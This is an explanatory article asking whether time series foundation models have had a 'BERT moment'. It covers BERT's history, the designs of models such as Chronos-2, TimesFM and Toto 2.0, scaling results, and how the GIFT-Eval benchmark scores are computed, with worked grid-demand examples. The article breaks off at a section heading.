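# Has forecasting had its "BERT moment"? Time series foundation models on public benchmarks and in industry

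## What the "BERT moment" was and what it would mean for time series

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales, a bearing's temperature each second, or a region's hourly electricity demand. Forecasting means estimating the values that come next. For decades forecasters mostly fitted a separate statistical model to each series, and later they trained neural networks on data from a single task. A time series foundation model (TSFM) is instead one large network trained on many series from many fields, which other people then apply to their own series with little or no further training.

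Both makers and critics of time series foundation models compare them with BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018. Within a few years, BERT had changed how most people in language processing worked. People in the field now ask whether forecasting has had its own "BERT moment", and the answer depends in large part on what they think BERT achieved.

### Three ways to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand

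Each day, electric grid operators forecast the next day's demand hour by hour and schedule power plants to match, as the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) explained in *Electric grid operators forecast load shapes to plan electricity supply* (2016). They have to call on plants held in reserve if demand is far above the forecast, and if it is far below, they have committed more plants than they needed, which can be costly for consumers.

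The series has a strong daily and weekly pattern. According to the EIA's *Hourly electricity consumption varies throughout the day and across seasons* (2020), US demand is usually lowest around 5 a.m., and in summer it peaks at about 5 or 6 p.m. Demand is lower on weekends and holidays than on weekdays. Because of this pattern, forecasters can do fairly well by copying each hour's value from the same hour yesterday, a crude method called the seasonal naive forecast. It is less reliable on Saturdays, because Friday was a working day, and when the weather changes.

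To do better, the operator can train a neural network. Suppose it has two years of hourly records, or 17,520 values. A program cuts them into examples, each with one week of history (168 hours) as the input and the next 24 hours as the right answer. Forecasters call the history the context and the period to forecast the horizon. Sliding this 192-hour window forward an hour at a time yields 17,329 overlapping examples. For each one, the network produces a forecast, the program measures the error, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Learning from examples that come with right answers is called supervised training. A supervised baseline is a model trained only on the target task's data and used as a standard of comparison.

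A pretrained model has already been trained in the same way on other people's series, perhaps traffic counts, retail sales, river levels and demand on other grids. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the continuation of each series is the right answer. The operator can then fine-tune the model, which means continuing the training on its own two years of records. It can also use the model for zero-shot forecasting, which means feeding in the last few weeks of demand and getting a forecast for tomorrow without changing the weights. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) defines a TSFM by its zero-shot use, as a network that people apply to new series without training it for the task.

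*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a long period in which networks were built for a single task. Much of the progress in that period came from training one network on a large collection of series instead of fitting each series separately. Researchers then found that a model trained on series with a given sampling frequency could forecast unfamiliar series without adjustment. Pretraining across fields and frequencies came after that.

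### What BERT did in 2018

BERT learned by filling gaps in text. In the sentence "The nurse closed the ___ because of the draught," a reader needs the words on both sides of the gap to guess "window" or "door". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) turned this into a training task in *BERT*. They picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random and trained the network to predict them from the surrounding text. A blank marker replaced 80% of the chosen tokens, a random token replaced 10%, and the other 10% were left unchanged. This mix was meant to keep the network from depending on the marker, which would not appear in later use. A second task was to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. The training text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, needed no labels.

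Adapting the pretrained network to a particular job took far less computation than pretraining it. For a job such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, Devlin and colleagues added one output layer and continued training on labelled examples. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, and this two-way choice adds only 2,048. Anyone starting from the published weights could reproduce any result in the paper within an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised processor, or within a few hours on a graphics card.

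BERT's headline result was on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT scored 80.5 on the official leaderboard, compared with 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT, an early predecessor of today's chatbots.

The usually quoted gap of 7.7 points is between BERT and GPT, which was also pretrained, so it does not measure pretraining against the older approach. The paper's task-by-task results, which leave out one problematic test, allow a better comparison. There BERT averages 82.1, GPT 75.1, and the best systems before GPT 74.0, which puts BERT about eight points ahead of those earlier systems. BERT also won on every task, including the smallest, which had only 2,500 training examples. On that task it scored 70.1, against 61.7 for the older systems and 56.0 for GPT. Across the whole paper, BERT set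 new records on eleven tasks with nearly the same network for each.

BERT also has an unusually clear record in products, beyond its benchmark results. In October 2019 Google announced, in *Understanding searches better than ever before*, that BERT would help rank the results for one in ten English-language searches in the United States. One of its examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system did not account for the word "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, while the system with BERT correctly interpreted the query as being about a Brazilian going to the United States. Google also acknowledged a failure. When asked which state lies south of Nebraska, BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska.

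These examples are hand-picked, and Google did not quantify the improvement in its results. Its later expansion of BERT is more persuasive, because Google could measure the effect on a vast number of searches. In October 2020, a year later, it reported using BERT on almost every English query, up from a tenth.

Other people made the same choice. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, described BERT as "pervasively adopted" among language researchers. They were explaining the term "foundation model", which their Stanford centre had coined for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. In November 2022, four years after BERT's release and with many newer models available, *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reported 24 million downloads of BERT in a single month. That is decent evidence that BERT was a default choice, though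 automated systems probably account for a good part of the downloads, so the figure is a poor count of users.

The phrase "BERT moment" is modelled on a similar change in computer vision some years earlier. In 2012, a deep neural network beat the next best entry by 41% in a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers soon noticed that the weights of such a network were an excellent starting point for quite different image tasks, sometimes with as little as one positive example per category. By 2018, Ruder wrote in *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, people in computer vision considered it foolhardy to do without pretraining. Language researchers were still mostly loading pretrained word vectors into the first layer of a network and training the rest from scratch. Ruder, writing before BERT appeared, predicted that within about a year they would be downloading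 whole pretrained models instead, and the prediction held up well.

### How the phrase reached forecasting

In November 2024, Xu, Gupta and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the comparison to three newer fields: genomics, satellite imaging and time series. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, they concluded that none of these fields had yet had its "BERT moment", by which they meant pretrained models that dominate traditional supervised ones. For time series, they based this on tests in which a carefully tuned version of a very old linear method performed about as well as most of the pretrained networks.

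After BERT, language researchers largely stopped comparing new pretrained models with supervised ones, which was reasonable because they had settled which approach was better. Xu and colleagues also objected that the newer fields were dropping the comparison before anyone had settled the question there. Many papers tested their model only against other foundation models, which the group called an echo chamber.

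A year later, on 7 December 2025, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, held a workshop in San Diego titled *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models: Have We Reached the 'BERT Moment'?* The organisers counted more than 20 new TSFMs in the previous year and described the benchmark evidence as mixed, with one collection of tests favouring the new models and others favouring simpler ones or showing a draw. The advance programme on the workshop's page, BERT2S's *Recent Advances in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), listed talks from both sides of the disagreement in the first hour and a half. Ameet Talwalkar, one of Xu's co-authors, was to speak on how TSFMs struggle to beat supervised baselines, and Mingsheng Long on a "BERT-style" foundation model for time series.

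BERT required full fine-tuning, so the organisers are wrong to contrast it with TSFMs on the grounds that TSFMs "still require full fine-tuning" to compete in real-world use. Devlin and colleagues updated every weight in the network for every task. The adaptation was still light because it took one extra layer, an hour or less of computing, sometimes only a few thousand examples, and no new network design. BERT was never a zero-shot model, and Bommasani and Liang chose the word "foundation" for something unfinished that others must build on. A TSFM that needed an hour of fine-tuning on a company's records would be about as easy to adapt as BERT was, and one that needed none would be easier to use.

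In March 2026 the BERT2S workshop's organisers published a summary of its panel discussion, *Have we reached the "BERT Moment" for Time Series?* The chair, Thomas Moreau, opened by asking why TSFMs had not seen the explosive adoption of language and image models, and the panellists gave different answers.

Talwalkar's explanation was that images and text had drawn most of the effort and computing power because they interest the general public. Felix Divo thought the reason was more technical, in that simple forecasting methods had been good enough for decades. In language, neural networks had beaten the old technique of counting short word sequences immediately and by a wide margin, but they had no such easy advantage in forecasting. Chenghao Liu and Qingsong Wen blamed fragmentation, since "time series" covers finance, medicine, weather and speech, and people who study brain signals seldom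 talk to people who study share prices.

It matters which explanation is right, because they lead to different predictions about the field. If resources were the obstacle, the gap should close as investment grows. But scale alone had not closed it. In Talwalkar's own earlier work, Xu and colleagues had noted that time series already had models of BERT's scale, meaning at least 100 million parameters (weights) and at least a hundred times as much pretraining data as the field's supervised tasks provide.

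Divo's explanation is less hopeful. On a regular series like grid demand, a good simple method may already be near the limit of what anyone can predict from the history, with the remaining error due to weather and chance. If so, no amount of pretraining data could produce a jump of BERT's size on such series, and TSFMs would have to prove useful where the history is short or the pattern is hard to model by hand.

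If fragmentation is the problem, pretrained models should do well on series like those they trained on and badly elsewhere. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern: zero-shot performance depended heavily on which fields the pretraining data covered. On unfamiliar real-world series, even fine-tuned TSFMs did not consistently beat smaller dedicated models by enough to justify their larger size.

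The panel also argued over whether a single general model is feasible. Liu warned against mixing datasets blindly, because the part of the signal that matters in music is nothing like the part that matters in share prices. Moreau added that some series are very regular and others close to chaotic, which makes it hard to tune one network for both. Talwalkar suggested giving the model text or video about the system alongside its measurements, to provide information the measurements leave out.

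There was more agreement that the field is fixated on forecasting scores. Liu observed that forecasts usually inform decisions, such as whether to buy a stock or how to treat a patient, and that a smaller average error does not always lead to a better decision. Divo wanted the same network to fill gaps in data, detect anomalies and classify series, because the name "foundation model" implies versatility.

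Asked what should happen next, Divo called for ease of use, a "ChatGPT moment" in which ordinary users could adapt a model to a new task without re-engineering it. Talwalkar asked for benchmarks that people can trust. He said the many existing ones were scattered, and nobody could tell from them which models work in practice. Wen named causal reasoning, or working out why a series behaves as it does. The organisers took up the call for benchmarks and announced a two-day sprint in Paris at the end of May 2026 to build a common benchmark covering forecasting, classification and anomaly detection.

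In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman (2026), co-author of a widely used forecasting textbook, called TSFMs a real shift in how organisations produce forecasts, but not yet a demonstrated shift in how accurate the forecasts are in general. A firm that once built, tuned and maintained a model for every series can now use one pretrained model for all of them, which is very useful to a team without a statistician even if accuracy doesn't improve. The BERT comparison tends to hide this distinction. Convenience and accuracy could improve separately in forecasting, but in language processing they improved together, so nobody needed to ask which of them made the moment.

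### Five tests for a BERT moment

"Has it happened?" is therefore too blunt a question. The sources above yield five narrower ones, and BERT passed all of them.

1. Do pretrained models clearly beat supervised ones? This is the definition that Xu and colleagues gave. A draw is not enough, because the supervised model is usually much cheaper to build and run. Hyndman adds a condition on the opponent: someone must have tuned it properly, which by his account is often not the case in papers that announce a victory.

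2. Do they need only a little adaptation? The test comes from the NeurIPS abstract, with the standard set by what BERT really required. A short run of fine-tuning on a modest amount of data is a pass. Months of engineering for each new plant or product line would be a failure, whatever the final accuracy.

3. Does one model serve many tasks? BERT2S records both halves of this demand. A general model should cope with series from very different fields, and it should do jobs other than forecasting. A model can manage the first and fail the second, or the reverse.

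4. Do the results hold on companies' own data? The workshop set out to examine the gap between what TSFMs promise and their use in the real world, and its *Call for Papers* (2025) asked for industrial benchmarks and for studies of usability on complex real-world problems. Hyndman gives firms the same advice in practical form: run the comparison on your own series, and don't rely on a vendor's leaderboard or even a public one. Google Search was BERT's version of this test.

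5. Have practitioners changed what they do by default? Xu and colleagues credit BERT's results with making fine-tuning the default approach in language processing, and the missing adoption was the first thing BERT2S's panel had to explain. The evidence to look for is what a forecaster tries first when a new series arrives. A count of new models says little about that: the 20 or more that appeared in a single year show how keen researchers are to build TSFMs, and a grid operator may still be using the method it used before.

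## How time series foundation models work, and where the likeness to language models ends

Most current TSFMs forecast in four steps. They rescale the numbers, cut them into short segments, pass the segments through a network and output a range of likely values for each future time step. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps in detail for a model built at Amazon. A small invented series is enough to follow them.

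### One series, step by step

Suppose a town's grid records demand every six hours, in megawatts. Three days give twelve readings:

- Day 1: 20, 30, 50, 40
- Day 2: 22, 32, 52, 42
- Day 3: 24, 34, 54, 44

The same network has to cope with series that run into the millions and series that never leave the thousandths, so the first step brings everything to a common scale. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the history, divides by its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

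scaled value = sinh⁻¹((value − mean) / standard deviation)

Here the mean is 37 and the standard deviation about 11.3. The first reading, 20, lies 1.50 standard deviations below the mean and becomes −1.20. The full set becomes:

- Day 1: −1.20, −0.59, 0.98, 0.26
- Day 2: −1.10, −0.43, 1.10, 0.43
- Day 3: −0.98, −0.26, 1.20, 0.59

The inverse hyperbolic sine hardly changes small numbers and compresses large ones roughly as a logarithm does. A spike 41 standard deviations above the mean would become 4.4, so one faulty meter reading can't dominate the other values.

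The second step cuts the series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that the network treats as single units. In the example, each day is one patch of four values. Real patches are longer, with 16 values in Chronos-2 and 32 in several newer models. Each value also gets a number for its position in time and a flag for whether it was observed, so a four-value patch enters the network as twelve numbers. A small subnetwork turns these into a longer list of numbers, called an embedding, that the rest of the network uses.

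Patches greatly reduce computation. These models usually use a transformer, the design behind BERT and today's chatbots, whose attention layers compare every unit of input with every other. Chronos-2 accepts up to 8,192 past values. Treating each value as a unit would require about 67 million comparisons, while grouping the values into 512 patches reduces that to about 262,000.

In the third step, Chronos-2 adds empty patches for the future and flags their values as unknown. Each attention layer calculates how much each patch should draw on every other patch, then blends their embeddings in those proportions. After many layers, the empty patch for day 4 holds information from days 1 to 3. The seasonal naive forecast for the next reading would be 24, the value at the same time yesterday. But readings at each time of day have risen by 2 megawatts a day, so a network that captures both the daily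 cycle and this rise should forecast about 26.

The output is a set of quantiles, values that the future reading should fall below with a stated probability. For example, the network might output −1.04, −0.86 and −0.66 as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the next reading. Undoing the scaling, with 37 + 11.3 × sinh(output), gives 23, 26 and 29 megawatts. If the quantiles are accurate, demand will fall between 23 and 29 megawatts four times in five. Chronos-2 produces 21 quantiles for every future step, from 1% to 99%.

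Training fits the quantiles by minimizing a penalty that weights misses above and below the forecast differently. For the 90% quantile of 29, the penalty is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if demand turns out to be 31, but only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if it is 27. (The real calculation uses scaled values.) Because an outcome above the forecast is penalized nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, the average penalty is smallest when about 90% of outcomes fall below the forecast.

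### Five designs

Designers have disagreed most about what the network's basic unit of data should be. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, trace this question to language modelling: "what counts as a token of a time series?"

The first Chronos, from 2024, followed language models most literally. *How Can Time Series Analysis Benefit From Multiple Modalities?* (2025) describes it as rounding scaled values into discrete tokens and feeding them to a language model. If the bins were a tenth of a unit wide, −1.20 and −1.18 would become the same token. Chronos forecasts by predicting the next token, so engineers could reuse a language network almost unchanged. However, rounding loses precision, and using one token for every reading means long histories require a lot of computation. Chronos-2 dropped the vocabulary and switched to patches.

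MOMENT (Goswami, Szafer and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pennsylvania, is the time series foundation model most like BERT. The researchers split each series of 512 values into 64 patches of eight, hid 30% of the patches at random (twice BERT's share) and trained the model to reconstruct them from the rest. They trained versions with 40, 125 and 385 million parameters on the Time Series Pile, which they assembled from four public collections because time series had no equivalent of the large text corpora. Reconstructing hidden patches prepares the model to fill gaps in data, and the researchers also intended it for classification, anomaly detection and forecasting.

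Google's TimesFM works more like GPT, predicting the next patch from the patches before it. Sen and Zhou (2024), in *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, reported pretraining it on 100 billion real data points. Each series provides many training examples, since the model makes a separate forecast at every boundary between patches. Early versions were weak at long forecasts because they predicted one patch at a time and treated each prediction as real history when making the next, which let errors accumulate.

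The BERT-like and GPT-like approaches have since largely merged. Contiguous patch masking, introduced with the model TiRex, blanks out runs of neighbouring patches during training. To forecast, a user appends blank patches to the end of the history, and the network fills them all in at once. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) adopted this method for the newest version of Google's model.

TiRex, from a group in Linz, Austria, processes the time axis with a recurrent network rather than a transformer. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the past and updates it with each new patch. A transformer compares each new patch with the whole stored history, so the computation grows with the length of the series. In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) fed the successor model 32 million steps of an artificial series, 4,000 times the longest history in its training, and its accuracy didn't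 drift. That matters for sensors that run continuously, though the model updates only every 32 readings.

Chronos-2's main addition was a way to connect series. Its layers alternate between time attention, which links the patches within one series, and group attention, which links different series at the same moment. A group can be three pumps on one pipe, or grid demand together with covariates, which are other series that help the forecast, such as temperature. If a covariate is known in advance, like a production schedule, the model also takes in its future values. Users declare which series belong together, and the model infers from their history how they are related, without any change to its weights.

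### The models of late 2026

The newest models share most of this design. All five in the table below forecast related series jointly and output quantiles. The summer's releases include *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) from Datadog, which sells monitoring software for computer systems. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) followed with *t0* in September, and Mistral with *Introducing Timestral* (2026) in October.

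| Model | Maker, date | Parameters | Training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toto 2.0 | Datadog, June 2026 | 4M, 22M, 313M, 1B and 2.5B | 5.04 trillion points (3.40 trillion for the two smallest): 57.5% synthetic, the rest Datadog's own system measurements | Khwaja and colleagues |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI and JKU Linz, July 2026 | 82.5M, of which 38.4M are active for a single series | About 30M series from the Chronos collection, 15M synthetic series and 2.5M from a public pretraining collection | Podest and colleagues |
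| TimesFM-3 | Google, August 2026 | 330M | Over 1 trillion points, real and synthetic | Jain and Sen |
| t0-beta | The Forecasting Company, September 2026 | 256M | For its 102M predecessor, t0-alpha: 89 public datasets and four synthetic collections | Meyer and colleagues |
| Timestral | Mistral, October 2026 | 5M, 28M, 123M and 209M | Synthetic pretraining | Mistral |

These networks are small by the standards of language models. TimesFM-3 is about as large as the larger 2018 BERT model, and only the two largest Toto 2.0 models are much bigger. Training also takes relatively little compute. TiRex-2's main training run took about 50 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and t0-alpha's took 28 hours on four.

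### Why makers train on invented series

Synthetic data plays a large role in training these models. In the last phase of t0-alpha's training, only 8% of the sampled series were real and unaltered. Chronos-2 learned how series relate to one another entirely from synthetic examples.

The main reason is scarcity. Public collections consist mostly of single series, and a network can't learn to use a covariate if its training data seldom contain a useful one. A program can supply as many as anyone wants. It first draws single series from simple recipes, for instance a weekly cycle, plus a slow trend, plus noise. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, an extended version of the 2025 paper, then couple the series in one of two ways. Some couplings act at once, as when a holiday hits sales in every shop on the same day. Others act after a delay, as when hospital admissions follow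 infections. A simple delayed coupling would be

xₜ = 0.5 × uₜ₋₃ + noise

where series x follows series u three steps later at half the size. The next example might have a delay of eleven steps and the opposite sign. No single delay is worth memorising, so the network has to learn how to find the delay from the history in front of it.

Developers also build the complications of real data into their synthetic series. TiRex-2's generator simulates stuck sensors, missing values and values rounded into steps. The t0 team added covariates that have no effect on the target, and the TiRex-2 team left some series independent of each other so that the network wouldn't learn to treat all series as connected.

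There is decent evidence that the couplings improve forecasts. Podest and colleagues retrained TiRex-2 several times, leaving out one kind of coupling each time. On a benchmark where 68 of 100 tasks involve several series or covariates, each omission lowered the skill score by 2 to 3 points. The skill score is the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. On a benchmark of mostly single series, the omissions made almost no difference, as one would expect.

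Khwaja and colleagues at Datadog used an automated search to choose the mixture of training data for a 10-million-parameter trial model, and it chose one with no public data. But when they later fine-tuned the largest model for a public benchmark, public data made up 45% of the best-performing mixture they reported. They admit that these results aren't intuitive. They also call data selection in the field ad hoc, and nobody yet has a good theory of which series a forecasting model should be trained on.

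### Where the comparison with language weakens

Language has a shared vocabulary. The word "window" means much the same thing in a novel as in an insurance claim, so what a network learns about it from one is useful in the other. *Foundation models for time series forecasting* (2025) contrasts this finite set of tokens with the continuous, unbounded values of a time series. *LLM-PS* (2025) argues that a single word has a clear meaning, but a time series conveys meaning only over a stretch of values. The 24 in the grid example, for instance, means nothing by itself.

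Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reply in *The language of time* that patches can serve as the missing words, because continuous patches can be sorted into a discrete vocabulary whose statistics closely resemble those of natural language. That may help explain why language-style networks train so well on time series. But this resemblance doesn't give the patches meanings. A curve that climbs steeply and then flattens could be a fever or a filling reservoir, and the two would continue quite differently.

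Scaling makes this worse by design. Multiplying all twelve grid readings by a thousand leaves the network's input exactly the same. This lets one model forecast series in megawatts or euros, but it also discards any information that depends on the unit. An engineer who knows that the town's cables carry at most 55 megawatts would rule out a forecast of 58, but the network can't, because it receives only the shape of the curve.

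The length of a time step also varies. *Large Language models for Time Series Analysis* (2025) lists sampling rate, noise and periodicity among the properties that differ widely between fields. A day is 24 steps in an hourly series, 96 in a quarter-hourly one and 4 in the example above. MOMENT gets no information about the sampling rate, and t0-alpha needs neither timestamps nor a stated frequency, so these models must infer the length of a cycle from the history. Sometimes the history is too short for that. Chronos-2's limit of 8,192 values covers 341 days of hourly readings, but at one reading every ten seconds it covers less than 23 hours, which is shorter than one daily cycle.

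A language model also picks up facts about the world from its training text, but early evidence suggested that these don't help with forecasting. *Chronicle* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, who took three forecasting methods built on language models and replaced the pretrained weights with fresh ones. Performance did not change. Goswami and colleagues found that MOMENT reached a lower training error when it started from random weights than when it started from a language model's weights. So the network design carries over from language to time series, but the learned content apparently doesn't. These experiments provide little evidence about a model that receives a written description of the plant along with its measurements, which is closer to what Talwalkar proposed at the NeurIPS workshop.

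"Zero-shot" also has a narrower meaning in forecasting than it does for chatbots. A chatbot can take on a kind of task it wasn't trained on, because the user can describe the task in words. In zero-shot forecasting, only the data are new, and the model has already performed the task millions of times in training. Chronos-2 can handle one series, several series, or series with covariates, but these are all forecasting tasks. Such a model could still need a new output layer and labelled examples before it could identify the fault in a pump.

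### The case that patterns carry over anyway

Defenders of TSFMs can accept most of this and still reasonably reply that forecasting may not need meanings. Daily cycles, trends, sudden jumps and delayed responses occur in both hospital and warehouse data. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) attributes zero-shot forecasting to learning such shared temporal patterns from large and diverse collections.

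Toto 2.0 is the best evidence that forecasting skill is not tied to subject matter. Its base models were trained only on measurements of computer systems, such as processor load, and on synthetic series. At release, they scored higher than the other foundation models on a benchmark that includes energy, retail and weather data.

Amazon's own tests in specialist fields support the same conclusion, with limits. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2 with the combined forecast that European health authorities use for respiratory infections in 31 countries. Chronos-2 has no built-in model of how infections spread, but it was competitive one week ahead and clearly better beyond that. On 110 components of German consumer prices, it matched standard statistical methods when it forecast each component alone and beat them when it forecast related products together.

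River flow was harder to forecast. The group scored these forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect. Given rainfall and other weather series, Chronos-2 reached a median of 0.68 across 1,582 German catchments without being trained for this task. A set of neural networks that hydrologists had trained on those catchments, using soil and elevation data as well, reached 0.90. The general patterns Chronos-2 had learned gave it much of its accuracy, but it needed fine-tuning on river data to match the networks. This fits Karaouli and colleagues' finding that zero-shot accuracy depends on which fields the pretraining covered.

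### What a larger model gains

Language models improved predictably as they grew, but until recently TSFMs did not, and larger versions were sometimes worse than smaller ones. Datadog's team trained five sizes of Toto 2.0 with the same recipe to see whether they could fix this. On two of three benchmarks, each model ranked above the next smaller one, while on the third the 313-million-parameter model slightly outperformed the 1-billion-parameter one. The three larger models also trained for longer, so size may not explain all of the improvement, but the team reports that the two smallest had stopped improving by the time their training ended.

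Larger models do forecast better, but the gains are small, and at present improving how a model is designed and trained helps more than adding parameters. Meyer and colleagues list the models' scores on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, using an error measure that covers the whole forecast distribution. Going from 22 million to 2.5 billion parameters, a factor of more than 100, lowers Toto 2.0's error by about 4%. The last eightfold increase, from 313 million, accounts for about 1%. In the same list, t0-beta scores slightly better than the largest Toto even though it has a tenth of the parameters, and TimesFM-3 beats both. Mistral reports that its 123-million-parameter model comes within 0.2% of its 209-million-parameter one.

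Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for a general rule, using 21 published models and 23 forecasting tasks. They fitted this formula:

log R = 0.966 + 0.043 log H − 0.362 log L − 0.00185 log N log L + 0.0222 (log L)²

R is the model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's error, H is the number of steps ahead, L is the number of past values supplied, and N is the number of parameters in millions. Model size and history length are multiplied together, so increasing the size reduces the error more when the history is longer. Going from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters cuts the error by about 8% with 1,024 past values and by about 9% with 4,096.

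Longer histories help less and less. For a model of 100 million parameters, the formula gives a 3% reduction in error for going from 1,024 past values to 2,048, and 1% for doubling again. Soon after that the benefit runs out. The group explains this with a simplified model in which the expected squared error is

σ² + a / (1 + bL)

The first term is noise that no amount of history can remove. The second comes from not knowing the rule the series follows, and it shrinks as the history grows. Suppose each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one, plus noise. The model is given the latest value, but it needs many past values to estimate the fraction accurately. A larger network can estimate more quantities of this kind, which is why it benefits more from a long history.

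The formula predicts averages better than individual results. For individual combinations of model size, history and horizon, its error is about 10%, as large as the whole gain it predicts from increasing model size from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters. On averaged results for Toto 2.0, which the group had left out of the fitting, its errors were only 1.1% and 1.5%. It is therefore a fair guide to whether size helps in general, but a poor one for choosing a model for a particular plant.

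Khwaja and colleagues suggest that the previous generation of TSFMs was the field's BERT moment and that Toto 2.0 resembles GPT-2, the 2019 language model that showed what scale could do. But a 9% improvement from a 600-fold increase in size looks more like support for Divo's view that many series have little left to predict. Even the Datadog team's largest model lost some of the pattern when they asked it to forecast 8,192 steps of a simple signal made of three regular waves. They concede that a properly fitted seasonal model would have continued the pattern cleanly.

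## How to read the public benchmark scores

In September 2026, Google's TimesFM-3 had the best scores among zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval, the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models, with a CRPS of 0.456 and a MASE of 0.667. Each score is the model's error relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over 97 very different tasks, so neither is in megawatts or percent. Lower is better for both. The scores are useful to a reader who knows how the averaging works, but because they average over such different tasks, they are a poor guide to accuracy at any particular plant.

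### Scoring one forecast

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, measures the accuracy of forecasts that give a single value for each time step. If a model outputs quantiles, the benchmarks use the median.

MASE = (average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the horizon) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history)

Here y is the actual value, ŷ is the forecast, and m is the number of steps in one season. The numerator is the size of the model's typical error. The denominator is how much the series usually changes from one season to the next. Dividing by it makes scores comparable between series in different units, such as megawatts and euros.

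The town grid example has three days of history, with four readings a day. Each reading on days 2 and 3 is 2 megawatts above the one a day earlier, so the MASE denominator is 2. If a model forecasts 26, 36, 56 and 46 for day 4 and demand turns out to be 27, 37, 55 and 47, the model misses by 1 every time and its MASE is 1/2 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecast repeats day 3 (24, 34, 54 and 44), misses by 2.5 on average and has a MASE of 1.25. Seasonal naive doesn't automatically score 1, because the denominator comes from the history and the forecast period may be harder to predict.

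The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) scores a model's whole predicted distribution against the actual outcome. GIFT-Eval approximates it from nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, using the same lopsided penalty used to train the models. The penalty is q times the distance between the outcome and the predicted quantile for level q if the outcome is above that quantile, and (1 − q) times the distance if it is below.

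CRPS ≈ average over the nine levels of (2 × total penalty / total of |y|)

The totals run over every series and every time step in the task.

Three quantiles are enough to show how this works. For the first reading of day 4, the network in the earlier example predicted 23, 26 and 29 megawatts as its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Demand was 27 megawatts, so the penalties are 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The average of the doubled penalties is 0.73 megawatts, and dividing that by the demand gives 0.027.

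A more confident model with quantiles of 25, 26 and 27 would have done better, at 0.47 megawatts. But if demand had jumped to 31, the confident model would have scored 4.5 and the cautious one 3.4. A narrow range therefore improves CRPS only when outcomes stay close to it. A model that outputs only the value 26 scores 1.0 when demand is 27, which is its absolute error. Adding a sensible range around 26 lowers that score by about a quarter, but some of the older methods on the public leaderboards may not give a range.

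The two measures also weight series differently. MASE scales each series' errors by how much that series usually moves, so a kiosk's sales count as much as a supermarket's. GIFT-Eval's CRPS adds up the penalties across all series in a task before dividing, so series with large values dominate the task's score.

### From 97 tasks to one number

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) built *GIFT-Eval* from 23 datasets with about 144,000 series from seven fields, including energy, transport, sales and cloud computing. They set aside the last tenth of each dataset for testing. A task is one dataset at one sampling frequency and one forecast horizon. Many datasets appear with a short horizon and again with horizons ten and fifteen times as long, so the 23 datasets yield 97 tasks. Most of the team worked at Salesforce, which hosts the leaderboard.

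On each task, GIFT-Eval divides the model's error by seasonal naive's error. In the grid example, that is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. It then takes the geometric mean of the 97 ratios:

score = exp( (1/97) × Σ log(model's error / seasonal naive's error) )

So the "MASE of 0.667" that people quote is a ratio of two MASEs, averaged over the tasks.

Suppose there were only two tasks. The model's error is half of seasonal naive's on one (a ratio of 0.5) and 20% larger on the other (1.2). The geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.5 × 1.2), or about 0.77. That looks like a 23% improvement, even though seasonal naive would have been the better choice on the second task.

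The geometric mean is still useful because its comparison of two methods doesn't depend on which one is the baseline. If a model halves seasonal naive's error on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than seasonal naive. If the model is the baseline instead, the average is again 1.25, and seasonal naive looks worse. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. Readers can also compare any two models by dividing their geometric mean scores, because the seasonal naive errors cancel out.

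Every task counts equally, however many series it contains. GIFT-Eval's 22,974 yearly series account for one of the 97 ratios, while its 22 series with a reading every ten seconds account for six, because they come from two datasets with three horizons each.

An average over such a mixture can hide large differences between groups of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) splits the GIFT-Eval results into eight structural groups. At short horizons, TimesFM-3's error ranges from 51% of seasonal naive's in the best group to 70% in the worst. TimesFM-3 leads in most groups, but in one group at medium horizons it scores 0.71 and Chronos-2 scores 0.61 (lower is better). A company whose series resemble that group would do better with Chronos-2, which ranks well below TimesFM-3 on the overall leaderboard.

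### fev-bench and its skill score

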